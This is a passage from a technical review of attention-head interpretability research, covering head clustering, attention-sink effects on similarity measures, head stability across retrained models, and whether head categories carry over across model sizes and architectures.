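| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.193 | 0.006 |

These figures are biased towards agreement, because Xu tried 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 clusters and kept the number that best matched the labels. The clustering itself did not use the labels, but choosing the best of five results can still raise the score.

A follow-up on OLMoE gives some idea of how much picking the best result can raise the ARI. Xu suspected that the heads' couplings depended on which experts a text used, and that pooling all the texts hid them. Dividing the natural texts into four groups by their experts raised the best ARI to 0.191, in one group of 637 texts. But four random groups also gave a best ARI of 0.085 on average, and as much as 0.151. Picking the best result can evidently produce a modest ARI even when the pooled texts show almost no agreement. This probably doesn't fully explain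 the dense models' figures, which are higher.

A low overall ARI can also hide a good match for one kind of head. In OLMo 1B, synthetic text produced a community of five first-layer heads, all of which had the current-token label. Their couplings with each other were 5.8 times as strong as their couplings with other heads. A 25-head community in Pythia 1B contained 10 of the model's 13 previous-token heads. In contrast, the community that Xu selected from the result with the highest ARI, Pythia 1B on natural text, had nine heads, of which six had no label. (All four communities selected in the dense models passed an ablation test, though one only weakly.)

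The clusters depended strongly on the text. When Xu clustered the same model's heads on synthetic text and again on natural text, the ARI between the two results was only 0.00–0.15. Some of this disagreement could come from noise in the fitted couplings, and comparing clusters from two halves of the same set of texts would show whether it does. Even so, a cluster found on one kind of text shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

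In the two dense models, replacing the Ising couplings with mutual information roughly doubled the agreement with the labels. Mutual information measures how much knowing one head's state reduces uncertainty about another's. If two heads have the same state on 80% of texts, their mutual information is about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. Unlike the Ising model, mutual information doesn't remove indirect links. This may help if many heads with the same label respond to a common cause, since the Ising model might keep only a few of the links between them. Xu used the Ising model throughout for comparability with earlier work and didn't ablate the communities that mutual information would produce.

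### Clusters that depend on one token

Two methods can also disagree because of how they treat the attention sink, the token that absorbs much of a head's attention in almost any text. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, illustrate this with three heads that attend to a sink and two other tokens:

| | Sink | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
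| Head P | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Head Q | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Head R | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Of the two non-sink tokens, P and Q both give the first four times as much attention as the second, while R does the opposite. With the sink included, however, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.032 nats between P and Q and 0.019 between P and R, so R seems closer to P than Q does. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one makes P and Q identical and puts R 0.193 nats from both.

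Papamichalis and Ruane asked which of two heads was closer to a third, using 50,000 sets of three heads in each of ten models. Removing the sink reversed the answer in 17–47% of cases, depending on the model and the distance measure. If distances with and without the sink were unrelated, the answer would change half the time.

They also repeated the clustering of BERT's heads with the Jensen–Shannon measure that Clark and colleagues had used. The ARI between the clusters with and without the sink was 0.01–0.05. In the usual version, which includes the sink, the most prominent cluster closely matched a group of 68 heads that attend to the separator token, but this match mostly disappeared without the sink. A clustering of attention patterns is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states whether it includes the sink.

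The Aitchison distance avoids mixing the two questions. It compares the ratios between attention weights, and it splits exactly into two parts:

$$d^2 = d_{\text{content}}^2 + (b - b')^2$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ measure how strongly each head favours the sink over the other tokens, and $d_{\text{content}}$ compares how the heads divide the rest of their attention. For P and Q, the sink part is 1.21 and the content part is zero. For P and R, the sink part is zero and the content part is 3.84.

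Neither part is the right basis for every purpose. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads that most resembled another head, measuring resemblance in two ways. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15 to about 2,094 when they chose the heads by Jensen–Shannon divergence with the sink included, but only to 64 when they used the content distance. In Pythia 1.4B, it rose from 20 to 33 with the divergence and to 378 with the content distance.

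### Should the unit be smaller than a head?

If one head can do several jobs, smaller units might be easier to sort. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divide each head into the singular directions of its weight matrices. They examined head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover. One direction separated names such as "Mary" from action words such as "gave", another responded strongly to names, and a third responded to the first token of the text.

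Ahmad and colleagues also trained the model to rely on as few directions as possible, without changing its weights. With about 9% of them, it still chose the right name 70% of the time, compared with 79% originally. This supports the idea that only a small part of each head matters for a given task. It is weaker evidence that the head has several functions, because recognising names and separating them from actions could both be steps in predicting a name. They acknowledge that they haven't established each direction's causal role, and that a real function might not correspond to a singular direction.

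A behaviour can also span several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* broke a small four-layer model into components. In the second layer, one query component and one key component, both active on nearly every token, directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query component greatly reduced this attention in all of those heads. The same query component also worked with a different key component, active on 16% of tokens, to direct attention to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries.

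The layer's most typical previous-token head took part in both behaviours and gave only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The label "previous-token head" is reasonable, but it leaves out one of the behaviours and implies that only this head has the other.

There is still a good case for keeping whole heads as the basic unit. A head is part of the model's design, so researchers studying the same model will agree on where each head begins and ends. Smaller units depend on the method used to find them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), for example, replaces an attention layer with many learned units that each write in one direction. Luger and colleagues object that such methods take a single behaviour that needs many output directions, such as copying, and split it into many units.

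Whole heads have also been precise enough for useful explanations. *HydraHead* cites the name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small, in which 26 heads in seven classes account for a task with several steps. Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that is unintelligible in each head separately but clear when several heads are viewed together. They suspect such cases exist, and they use heads as a stand-in until researchers know what better units look like.

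Keeping heads separate can preserve information that a shared component would hide. In the four-layer model, the heads that attended to recent tokens mostly seemed to read different parts of the residual stream, so they probably passed on different information even though they shared an attention mechanism.

The behaviours inside one head aren't fully independent, either, because they share a softmax. If a line break receives more of a head's attention, less remains for the previous token. Through this competition, a head can attend to one kind of token when that kind is present and to another kind otherwise. Studying the two behaviours separately would miss that rule. To test directly whether a polysemantic head can be divided, Luger and colleagues propose finding weights for three new heads that each perform one of the line-width head's behaviours, then checking whether the three together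 reproduce the original head's output.

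## Do the same heads return when a model is trained again?

Training starts from random weights, so training the same design twice on the same data produces two different models. If one has an induction head, the other may have one too, but researchers can't find it by looking for the same head number. A layer adds up the outputs of all its heads, so swapping the weights of head 3 and head 7 doesn't change what the model computes. Researchers need another way to decide which heads in the two models count as the same.

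Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond, including what they do, where they are and when they develop. Saying that heads "return" in a refit can mean at least four things:

- **Kind:** every refit has at least one head that meets a definition, such as that of a previous-token head.
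- **Position:** those heads are in the same layer.
- **Time of emergence:** they appear at about the same point in training.
- **Inventory:** the refits have the same number of heads of each kind, so that all the heads in one can be paired with heads in another.

### Matching heads across 1,210 models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali and colleagues compared heads in 26 designs of small GPT-like models. Twenty-four of these cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward blocks, and two training algorithms. The researchers trained each of the 24 designs 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two are versions of GPT-2 small, each trained five times on 9 billion tokens.

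They measured the stability of a head as follows:

1. Choose one refit as the anchor and pick one of its heads.
2. Run the anchor and another refit on the same 100 prompts. For each prompt, write out the head's attention pattern as one long list of weights, and calculate its cosine similarity with the pattern of every head in the same layer of the other refit.
3. Average each head's similarity over the prompts and keep the highest average.
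4. Repeat this for all the other refits and average the results.

If $A_h(p)$ is the pattern of head $h$ on prompt $p$, $P$ is the set of prompts and $N$ is the number of refits, the stability of an anchor head is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\text{other refits}} \; \max_{h'} \; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_h(p),\, A_{h'}(p)\big)$$

where $h'$ runs over the heads in the same layer of the other refit. A head whose best matches in three other refits score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 has a stability of 0.7. Attention patterns are convenient for this because their rows and columns are tokens, which are the same in every refit.

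### The dip in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5, then rose towards the last layer. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was always between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

Bali and colleagues tested whether middle-layer heads had moved to a different layer by repeating the search with heads from all layers as candidates. The scores rose slightly, as they would with any larger set of candidates, but the dip remained. For most heads, the best match was at a similar depth, although middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did. This is good evidence that heads return at roughly the same depth, at least when they have a match.

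The near-perfect score in layer 1 could arise even if individual heads don't return, because heads within the early and late layers are also the most alike. If all eight heads in a layer are similar, each will have a good match in any refit, whether or not it has an individual counterpart there. Comparing each head's best match in the refit with its similarity to the other heads in its own layer would help to separate the two explanations.

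A stability of 0.70 could also reflect very little agreement. If two heads both give 0.6 of their attention to the first token and 0.4 to one other token, but never the same one, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.69$$

The comparison is worth repeating without the attention sink, although the heads in these models may not attend very strongly to the first token. Papamichalis and Ruane found that removing the sink changed which heads looked similar in ten other models.

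### Longer prompts and the first two rows

Stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, especially in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues tested this by cutting 20 prompts of 50 words down to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 words. They attribute the fall to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but part of the fall could come from how they measured stability.

Consider a perfect previous-token head and a perfect first-token head. As in the example tables, their first two rows match, and after that they have no attention in common. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, each pattern contains $n$ weights of 1, and two of these coincide, so

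$$\cos = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n}} = \frac{2}{n}$$

This is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty. These values follow from the definition of cosine similarity and aren't in the study. The less tidy example heads on "Then red fox and red" have a similarity of 0.48, which drops to 0.07 without the first two rows.

The early rows also raise the score of a partial match. If two heads agree completely in the first two rows and have a similarity of $c$ in each of the others, their overall similarity is roughly

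$$c + \frac{2(1-c)}{n}$$

For $c = 0.6$, this falls from 0.76 at five tokens to 0.62 at fifty, even though the heads agree just as well in every later row. For $c = 0.95$, it falls only from 0.97 to 0.95. The measure alone would therefore produce a steeper fall in the middle layers, where matches are worse.

The causal mask makes it easy to check how much of the fall this explains. Later tokens can't affect earlier rows, so the pattern for a 5-word prompt is exactly the top left corner of the pattern for the 50-word version. Scoring each row separately would show whether agreement keeps falling after the first few rows.

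The early rows can't explain the dip itself. The 100 prompts in the main experiment were meant to have 15 to 80 tokens, and at those lengths the first two rows add at most about 0.05 to a similarity of 0.6.

### Weight decay and sharper attention

Half of the designs used Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a model's weights. The other half used AdamW, a variant with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because they had noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable.

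That correlation was negative in all 18 designs with at least four layers, with a median of −0.69 and a range from −0.03 to −0.96. The two-layer designs had correlations of exactly −1 or 1, but these are meaningless because a straight line always fits two points. The consistency is convincing, but a correlation across layers can't show that large query weights cause instability, since both could depend on depth for separate reasons.

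AdamW, which applies weight decay, provides a more direct test. It raised stability clearly in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward blocks, but only slightly in the 2- and 4-layer models with feed-forward blocks. It also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers. The models predicted text about as well as before, so weight decay seems worth using when training models to study their heads.

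It's less clear that AdamW makes refits learn the same heads. Larger query weights produce larger attention scores, which make the softmax sharper, and disagreement between sharp patterns lowers cosine similarity much more. For example, two heads that attend most to different tokens might have scores of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) over three tokens. After the softmax, their similarity is 0.69. Tripling the query weights changes the scores to (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and the similarity drops to 0.10, although each head still attends most to the same token as before. AdamW might therefore raise stability partly by keeping attention more spread out. Comparing the entropy of the heads under the two algorithms would help test this.

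### When several heads share a match

The matching procedure lets any number of anchor heads choose the same partner. Bali and colleagues present this as an advantage because it avoids having to solve for the best overall pairing, and the result still doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered. But it means that high stability can hide differences in inventory. These invented similarities show how:

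| | Refit head C | Refit head D |
|---|---|---|
| **Anchor head A** | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| **Anchor head B** | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Both anchor heads match C best, so their average score is 0.93. If each head must have its own partner, the best pairing is A with C and B with D, and the average falls to 0.68. The anchor has two heads of a kind that appears only once in the refit, and the first score doesn't reflect this difference.

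The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing efficiently. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) uses it to pair the heads of two models before matching the models themselves. Euclidean distance gave more stable results across datasets than the other distances tested for comparing heads.

Best matching suits tests of whether a kind of head returns, while one-to-one pairing suits tests of whether the whole inventory returns, including the number of heads of each kind. If one refit has two previous-token heads and another has three, one-to-one pairing makes the extra head look unstable, even though its kind has returned.

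### Steadier residual streams

Refits with different heads still make similar predictions, so Bali and colleagues also compared their residual streams. In every design, the residual streams were more similar across refits than the heads were, with little difference between Adam and AdamW. They suggest that the shared training goal and the residual stream's direct path through the model push refits towards similar representations.

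However, the study used cosine similarity between attention patterns for the heads and CKA for the residual stream. These measures have different scales, so a CKA of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.7 don't show that the residual stream is more stable. It would be fairer to compare how far each score rises above its value for shuffled prompts.

CKA also ignores rotations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, based on a two-layer transformer and Pythia 70M, that retrained models learn the same features but represent them in rotated directions. If so, their residual streams would be similar under CKA but not in a direct comparison of weights or coordinates.

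Rotation can't explain the dip in the heads, though, because it leaves every attention pattern unchanged. More likely, refits divide similar work differently. For example, one refit could copy names with a single head and another could split that job among three, with nearly the same total output.

### Are unstable heads important?

The failure of unstable heads to return matters more if those heads affect a model's predictions. Bali and colleagues zeroed each head in the anchor, measured how much perplexity rose, and correlated the rise with the head's stability within each layer. The correlations tended to become more negative with depth, which would mean that in later layers, less stable heads affect predictions more than stable heads in the same layer.

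The paper's summary presents this as a finding, but the evidence is weak. The paper itself describes the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The data don't show that unstable heads are unimportant either, so researchers can't safely ignore them. (Whether a head's category predicts the damage from ablating it is a separate question.)

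### The same time but not the same layer

Trott followed previous-token heads through the training of nine refits of Pythia 14M, a very small model with six layers of four heads each. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each refit on sentences from ten English stories and measured the average attention each head gave to the previous token.

In all nine refits, the highest score began to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion tokens. Between refits of the same size, the curves of this score had an average correlation of 0.99. Two curves that start low, rise once and level off will always have a high correlation, so the shared timing of the rise is more informative. The timing is approximate because the Pythia models have no saved versions between steps 512 and 1,000.

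The strongest heads tended to be in layer 3 in some refits and layer 4 in others. Trott concludes that previous-token heads appear at a consistent time in training but not in a consistent position. This may understate how consistent their position is, since layers 3 and 4 are next to each other in the middle of the model. The findings about position also depend on the measure. They changed when Trott divided attention to the previous token by attention to the current token, but the findings about timing stayed the same.

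Induction heads also seem to have a predictable time of emergence. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training updates before induction heads appear:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of texts the model sees in each update, and $C$ is the length of each text in tokens. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts emergence after about 2,800 updates if each update uses 16 texts, and after about 780 if each uses 512. The researchers trained six combinations of $B$ and $C$ with three random seeds each, and the seed had little effect on the time of emergence.

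When a kind of head appears probably depends much more on the training setup than on the random start. Timing is therefore a useful check on whether a refit has developed normally. But two heads appearing at the same time is weak evidence that they are alike in other ways, because heads with different jobs can also appear together.

### Heads that respond to ambiguous words

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model choose between the meanings of a word such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". For each head, they measured how strongly the ambiguous word attended to the word that settled its meaning. They also tested how well the distance between the model's representations of a word in two sentences predicted people's judgments of how related its meanings were.

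In the main version of Pythia 14M, the attention of heads 1 and 2 in layer 3 to the clarifying word rose at about the same time as the model's performance. Setting their query and key weights to zero, which makes them spread their attention evenly, damaged performance more than doing the same to two other heads in the layer.

The researchers then repeated the attention and performance measurements on nine refits, using all 154 saved versions of each. In every refit, attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half of the refits and in layer 4 in the rest.

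This looks like a second kind of head that returns at the same time but not in the same layer, though the two studies may have found many of the same heads. In the sentences used for the refits, the clarifying word always came right before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would score very well. Rivière and Trott tested for this in the main model by inserting a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2, which had scored higher on the original sentences, mostly switched to "of".

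They didn't repeat that test or the ablation on the refits. The refit results are therefore good evidence that retraining again produces heads that attend strongly to the clarifying word, but not that it again produces heads specialised for ambiguity. Running the "sort of" sentences through the nine refits would be a simple way to check for that specialisation.

### Counting every head in four refits

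Wang and colleagues, who clustered heads by how their learning coefficients changed during training, also retrained their two-layer model three times. They labelled all 16 heads in each refit, which allows a direct comparison of inventories. The table gives the number of each head within its layer, counting from 0. The previous-token and current-token heads are all in the first layer, and the induction heads are all in the second:

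| Refit | Previous-token | Current-token | Induction | Number of multigram heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 | 11 |

All four kinds of head return in every refit, in the same layers where the table allows a comparison, but the exact counts differ between refits. The two refits with two previous-token heads are also the two with two induction heads. These counts could be linked, since induction heads use what previous-token heads write, but with only four refits the match would happen by chance one time in six.

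Finding the same types of head in the same layers is less surprising in a two-layer model than it would be in a deeper one. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, so it can only be in the second. The numbers of multigram heads are similar partly because Wang and colleagues gave that label to every head that didn't fit another category. Two training runs could each produce 13 multigram heads that help with quite different sequences of tokens.

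The heads' development was more consistent than their numbers. When the researchers applied the clusters from the first refit's learning-coefficient curves to the other three refits, most heads were grouped with others of the same type. Some first-layer heads were exceptions, including a current-token head in the third refit that didn't stand out from the rest.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four training runs of the same model design by how their heads respond to different tokens. They made small changes to each head's weights and measured how the loss on a particular token moved with the model's overall loss. This gave each token in its context 16 values, one per head. They then drew a map that placed tokens with similar values near each other. Induction patterns, numbers, spaces, and the beginnings and ends of words each tended to occupy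 the same region of the map in all four runs.

The maps suggest that the refits divide up text in similar ways, but they can't show that individual heads return. Renumbering the heads wouldn't change the distances between tokens, and several heads in one refit could together do what a single head does in another. Much of the resemblance may not reflect differences between heads, because in the first refit 95% of the variation lay along one direction in which all the heads responded alike.

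Four refits are too few to show how much inventories normally vary. Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their models, so researchers could apply the same labels to 50 refits of each small design and count how often one, two or more induction heads develop.

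## Do the categories carry over to other sizes and architectures?

Unlike retrained copies of one model, models of different sizes or architectures can have different numbers of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, so their heads can't all be paired one to one. Even when the counts match, a head's layer and index mean little outside its own model. *LEMON* (2026) compares Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, on an attention measure that helps detect made-up answers. The measure gives a strong signal in some heads of both models, but those heads are in different places. For head 13 of layer 30, the measure is near its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral.

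### Putting different models on one scale

Researchers usually replace a layer's number with its relative depth. In a model with $L$ layers, counted from 0, layer $\ell$ has a relative depth of $\ell/(L-1)$. Layer 3 of a 12-layer model and layer 6 of a 23-layer model both have a relative depth of 0.27.

Relative depth is only useful if different models do similar work at similar depths. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, provide a rough test with 67 open models of 270 million to 117 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's attention to a token by the length of the vector it writes from that token, then expressed the head's total as a share of the model's total. They sorted the heads into ten depth bins and correlated the resulting profiles between models:

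| Pair of models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A model and one trained further from it | 0.99 |
| Same family, different size or version | 0.78 |
| Same architecture, different family | 0.82 |
| Different architectures | 0.37 |
| Any two models, with each model's heads shuffled | 0.00 |

So relative depth is a good guide within one architecture but a weak one between architectures. But the profiles only describe how much heads write at each depth, so two models with the same profile could have entirely different kinds of head.

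Thresholds have to stay fixed too, or a change in the definition will look like a change in the models. Xu used one induction threshold throughout, although it missed some contributing heads in Pythia 1B.

Larger models usually have more heads, so shares are more informative than counts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts heads that take part in simple logic problems into three roles: splitting, transmission and fact retrieval. With one prompt order, it found 66, 129 and 175 such heads in Qwen3-8B, and 87, 169 and 217 in Qwen3-14B. All three counts are higher in the larger model, but the shares are nearly the same (18%, 35% and 47% in Qwen3-8B, and 18%, 36% and 46% in Qwen3-14B). Reversing the prompt order changed the shares much more, to 29%, 29% and 42% in Qwen3-8B.

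### From 124 million parameters to a billion

Xu's panel of models is the most direct comparison of standard head categories across sizes. It starts with a 124-million-parameter model of GPT-2's design and goes up to three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu first ranked the heads of the smaller models by how varied their outputs were over the whole of training:

$$I = \sum_t \max(\text{PR}_t - 1,\ 0)\; \Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

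Here $\text{PR}_t$ is a version of the participation ratio at saved version $t$, computed from an entropy. A head that always writes in one direction scores zero. Xu then labelled the top of each list:

| Label | 124M: top 30 of 144 | Pythia 160M: top 30 of 144 | Pythia 410M: top 30 of 384 | Pythia 410M: top 80 of 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 9 | 9 | 14 | 25 |
| Current-token | 14 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
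| Induction | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First-token | 0 | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

(The last column adds up to 79, so one head is missing from the published counts.)

The two columns for Pythia 410M show why the length of the list matters. Thirty heads are 21% of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M but only 8% of the 384 in Pythia 410M. If we compare the top 30 in both models, first-token heads seem to halve and previous-token heads seem to increase by half. The top 80 heads in Pythia 410M are also 21% of its total. If we compare that list with the top 30 in Pythia 160M, previous-token heads make up 6.5% of all heads in the larger model and 6.3% in the smaller one, while first-token heads make up 5% and 4%.

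Xu concludes that a constant 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work. But the lists cover 21% of each model, and most of the heads on them got a label, so the result could hardly have been very different. The lists also leave out most first-token heads, which make up at least 70% of Pythia 410M. Xu's second method counts heads whose induction scores exceed nearly all the scores for random targets. It gives 18.1% and 18.5% for the two smaller Pythia models, but 25.8% for Pythia 1B, 4.7% for OLMo 1B and 27.3% for OLMoE-1B-7B. These figures rule out a general constant, and even within Pythia only the two smaller models fall in the 17–19% range.

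Xu's other regularity concerns previous-token heads. Each of the three smaller models has one head with an extreme previous-token ratio. The table adds the larger models:

| Model | Heads | Highest previous-token ratio | Relative depth of that head | Heads with induction ratio of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 144 | 27,776 | 0.55 | 5 or 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 81,792 | 0.27 | Not reported |
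| Pythia 410M | 384 | 23,634 | 0.22 | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 98 million | 0.20 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 10,477 | 0.73 | 3 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 256 | 5,178 | 0.53 | 4 |

Every model has at least one very sharp previous-token head, which is good evidence that the category carries over. It is doubtful that each model has exactly one, because Pythia 1B has a second head with a ratio above a million and OLMoE has three above 2,000. If Xu divides by measured attention to the other tokens, a ratio of 5,178 means about 95% of attention is on the previous token and 23,634 means about 99%, so the difference between a sharp head and an extreme one is small. The previous-token head's depth seems to depend on the model family, since it is between 0.20 and 0.27 in all three Pythia models and above 0.5 in the others.

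Induction heads also appear in every model, but the number varies. Pythia 410M has 11, more than the 124M model, but their individual scores are lower (at most 203, compared with 681). Only three of the 11 were among the top 30 heads by output variety, so a search limited to those 30 would have missed the other eight. Xu interprets the higher count and lower scores as induction spreading over more heads as models grow. However, induction heads make up a smaller share of all heads in Pythia 410M (about 3%, compared with 4%), and Pythia 1B has only three. Pythia 1B has more parameters than Pythia 410M but a third as many heads, so the number of heads may matter more than the number of parameters.

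Another result fits Xu's reading better. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads it had identified in models of three sizes. The 0.5B and 1.5B models fell to chance at predicting repeated token sequences, while the 3B model stayed above chance. The 3B model could have more heads that do a little induction but fall below the cut-off, or it could do the task another way.

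### When the heads form

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) argued early on that findings from small models carry over to larger ones, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in training. For each of four tasks, such as choosing the right name or a verb that agrees with its subject, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

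In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads didn't always keep the same function. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps by which Pythia 160M predicts the name, then measured how much each step mattered in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50% and stayed steady through training. The circuits differed slightly between models. For example, duplicate-token heads took part in the larger models' circuits but not in Pythia 160M's.

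This is good evidence that, on simple tasks and within one model family, the same kinds of head do the same task across a fortyfold range of sizes. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data with the same number of tokens per update, so the shared timing could come from the shared training setup. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

Xu's companion study follows three models from outside and inside that family: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. It applies the same thresholds to eight to ten saved versions of each. The table shows the number of training tokens, in billions, at the first version that reached each milestone:

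| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10% first-token heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% first-token heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| 70% first-token heads | Never | 264 | 1,677 |
| Final share of first-token heads | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

Many of these figures are upper limits because OLMoE's first public checkpoint had already been trained on 20 billion tokens, and the Pythia checkpoints in the study jump from 1 billion to 6 billion tokens.

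Xu concludes that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than first-token heads in the OLMo and OLMoE models. This compares the formation of three induction heads with the formation of first-token heads across half of the model. At 20 billion tokens, OLMoE already had about nine first-token heads, more than its few induction heads. First-token heads clearly keep increasing in number long after induction heads have formed, but only OLMo 1B gives much evidence that they also start later.

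The shape of the increase differed too. In OLMo 1B, the share of first-token heads jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring versions, but it rose gradually in the other two models. Xu lists OLMo and OLMoE as trained on the same data, DCLM, and attributes the difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design. That is plausible, but there is only one training run of each model, and the jump happened somewhere in the 147 billion tokens between the two OLMo versions. Pythia differs from OLMo in both data and design, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each.

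Batch size can also affect when induction heads form, but it probably explains little of the gap between Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, since both saw about 2.1 million tokens per update. Aoyama and colleagues found that with larger batches and longer texts, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Their formula implies that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as $B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$, where $B$ is the number of texts per update and $C$ is their length, so doubling the number of texts per update adds about 55%.

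In all three models, the set of induction heads changed after it first formed. Only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final set were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads lost the pattern almost completely and became duplicate-token heads. Ablating one of them at the end of training still reduced accuracy on the induction test by 3.1 percentage points, from a baseline of 4.8%. Three induction heads in Pythia 1B became first-token heads instead, and ablating them no longer did any harm. In all three models, heads that became first-token heads remained so.

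Xu's results support part of what Tigges and colleagues found, since the function also persists in other families when the individual heads performing it change. The agreement is weaker for tasks that need several steps. Xu reports that the attention pattern with the largest causal effect on such a task differs between the three 1B models, so a test designed for name prediction in one family may identify the wrong heads in another.

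### Heads that many tasks need

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, started from damage instead of attention patterns. (This is a different Xu.) They zeroed random sets of heads in three Llama and three Qwen 2.5 models and recorded the accuracy $y$ after each run. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if run $i$ removed head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $x_j$ be the effect of removing that head. With $M$ runs and a baseline accuracy of $\beta_0$, they estimated the effects by minimising

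$$\frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The second term pushes most of the estimates to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter much. The method needs 100 to 400 runs, whereas testing every head of Llama 3.1 8B separately would take 1,024.

Some heads turned up for several unrelated tasks, and the researchers called these universal heads. They found them in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first two layers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from removing one head. It includes every universal head in the second layer of the Llama models and the only one in each Qwen model:

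| Model | Layer, head (from 0) | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1, 29 | −81 | −63 | 0 | −38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1, 31 | −81 | −41 | −8 | −26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1, 23 | −66 | −49 | −4 | −33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1, 29 | −41 | −32 | −8 | −23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1, 31 | −42 | −32 | −2 | −24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0, 3 | −41 | −44 | +21 | −5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0, 27 | −20 | −45 | 0 | −2 |

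Removing head 29 in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B led to wrong answers. The model also often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on maths problems, and it answered every request in one programming test with a function that checks for prime numbers.

The matching positions in the Llama models are less surprising given that Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training what was left. Heads 29 and 31 in the 1B model may well descend from the same heads in the 8B model, so the three Llama models are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The Qwen heads are also early, but they aren't at the end of their layers, and removing them barely affects the general tests. "Universal" therefore describes them only loosely, though it describes the Llama heads fairly well.

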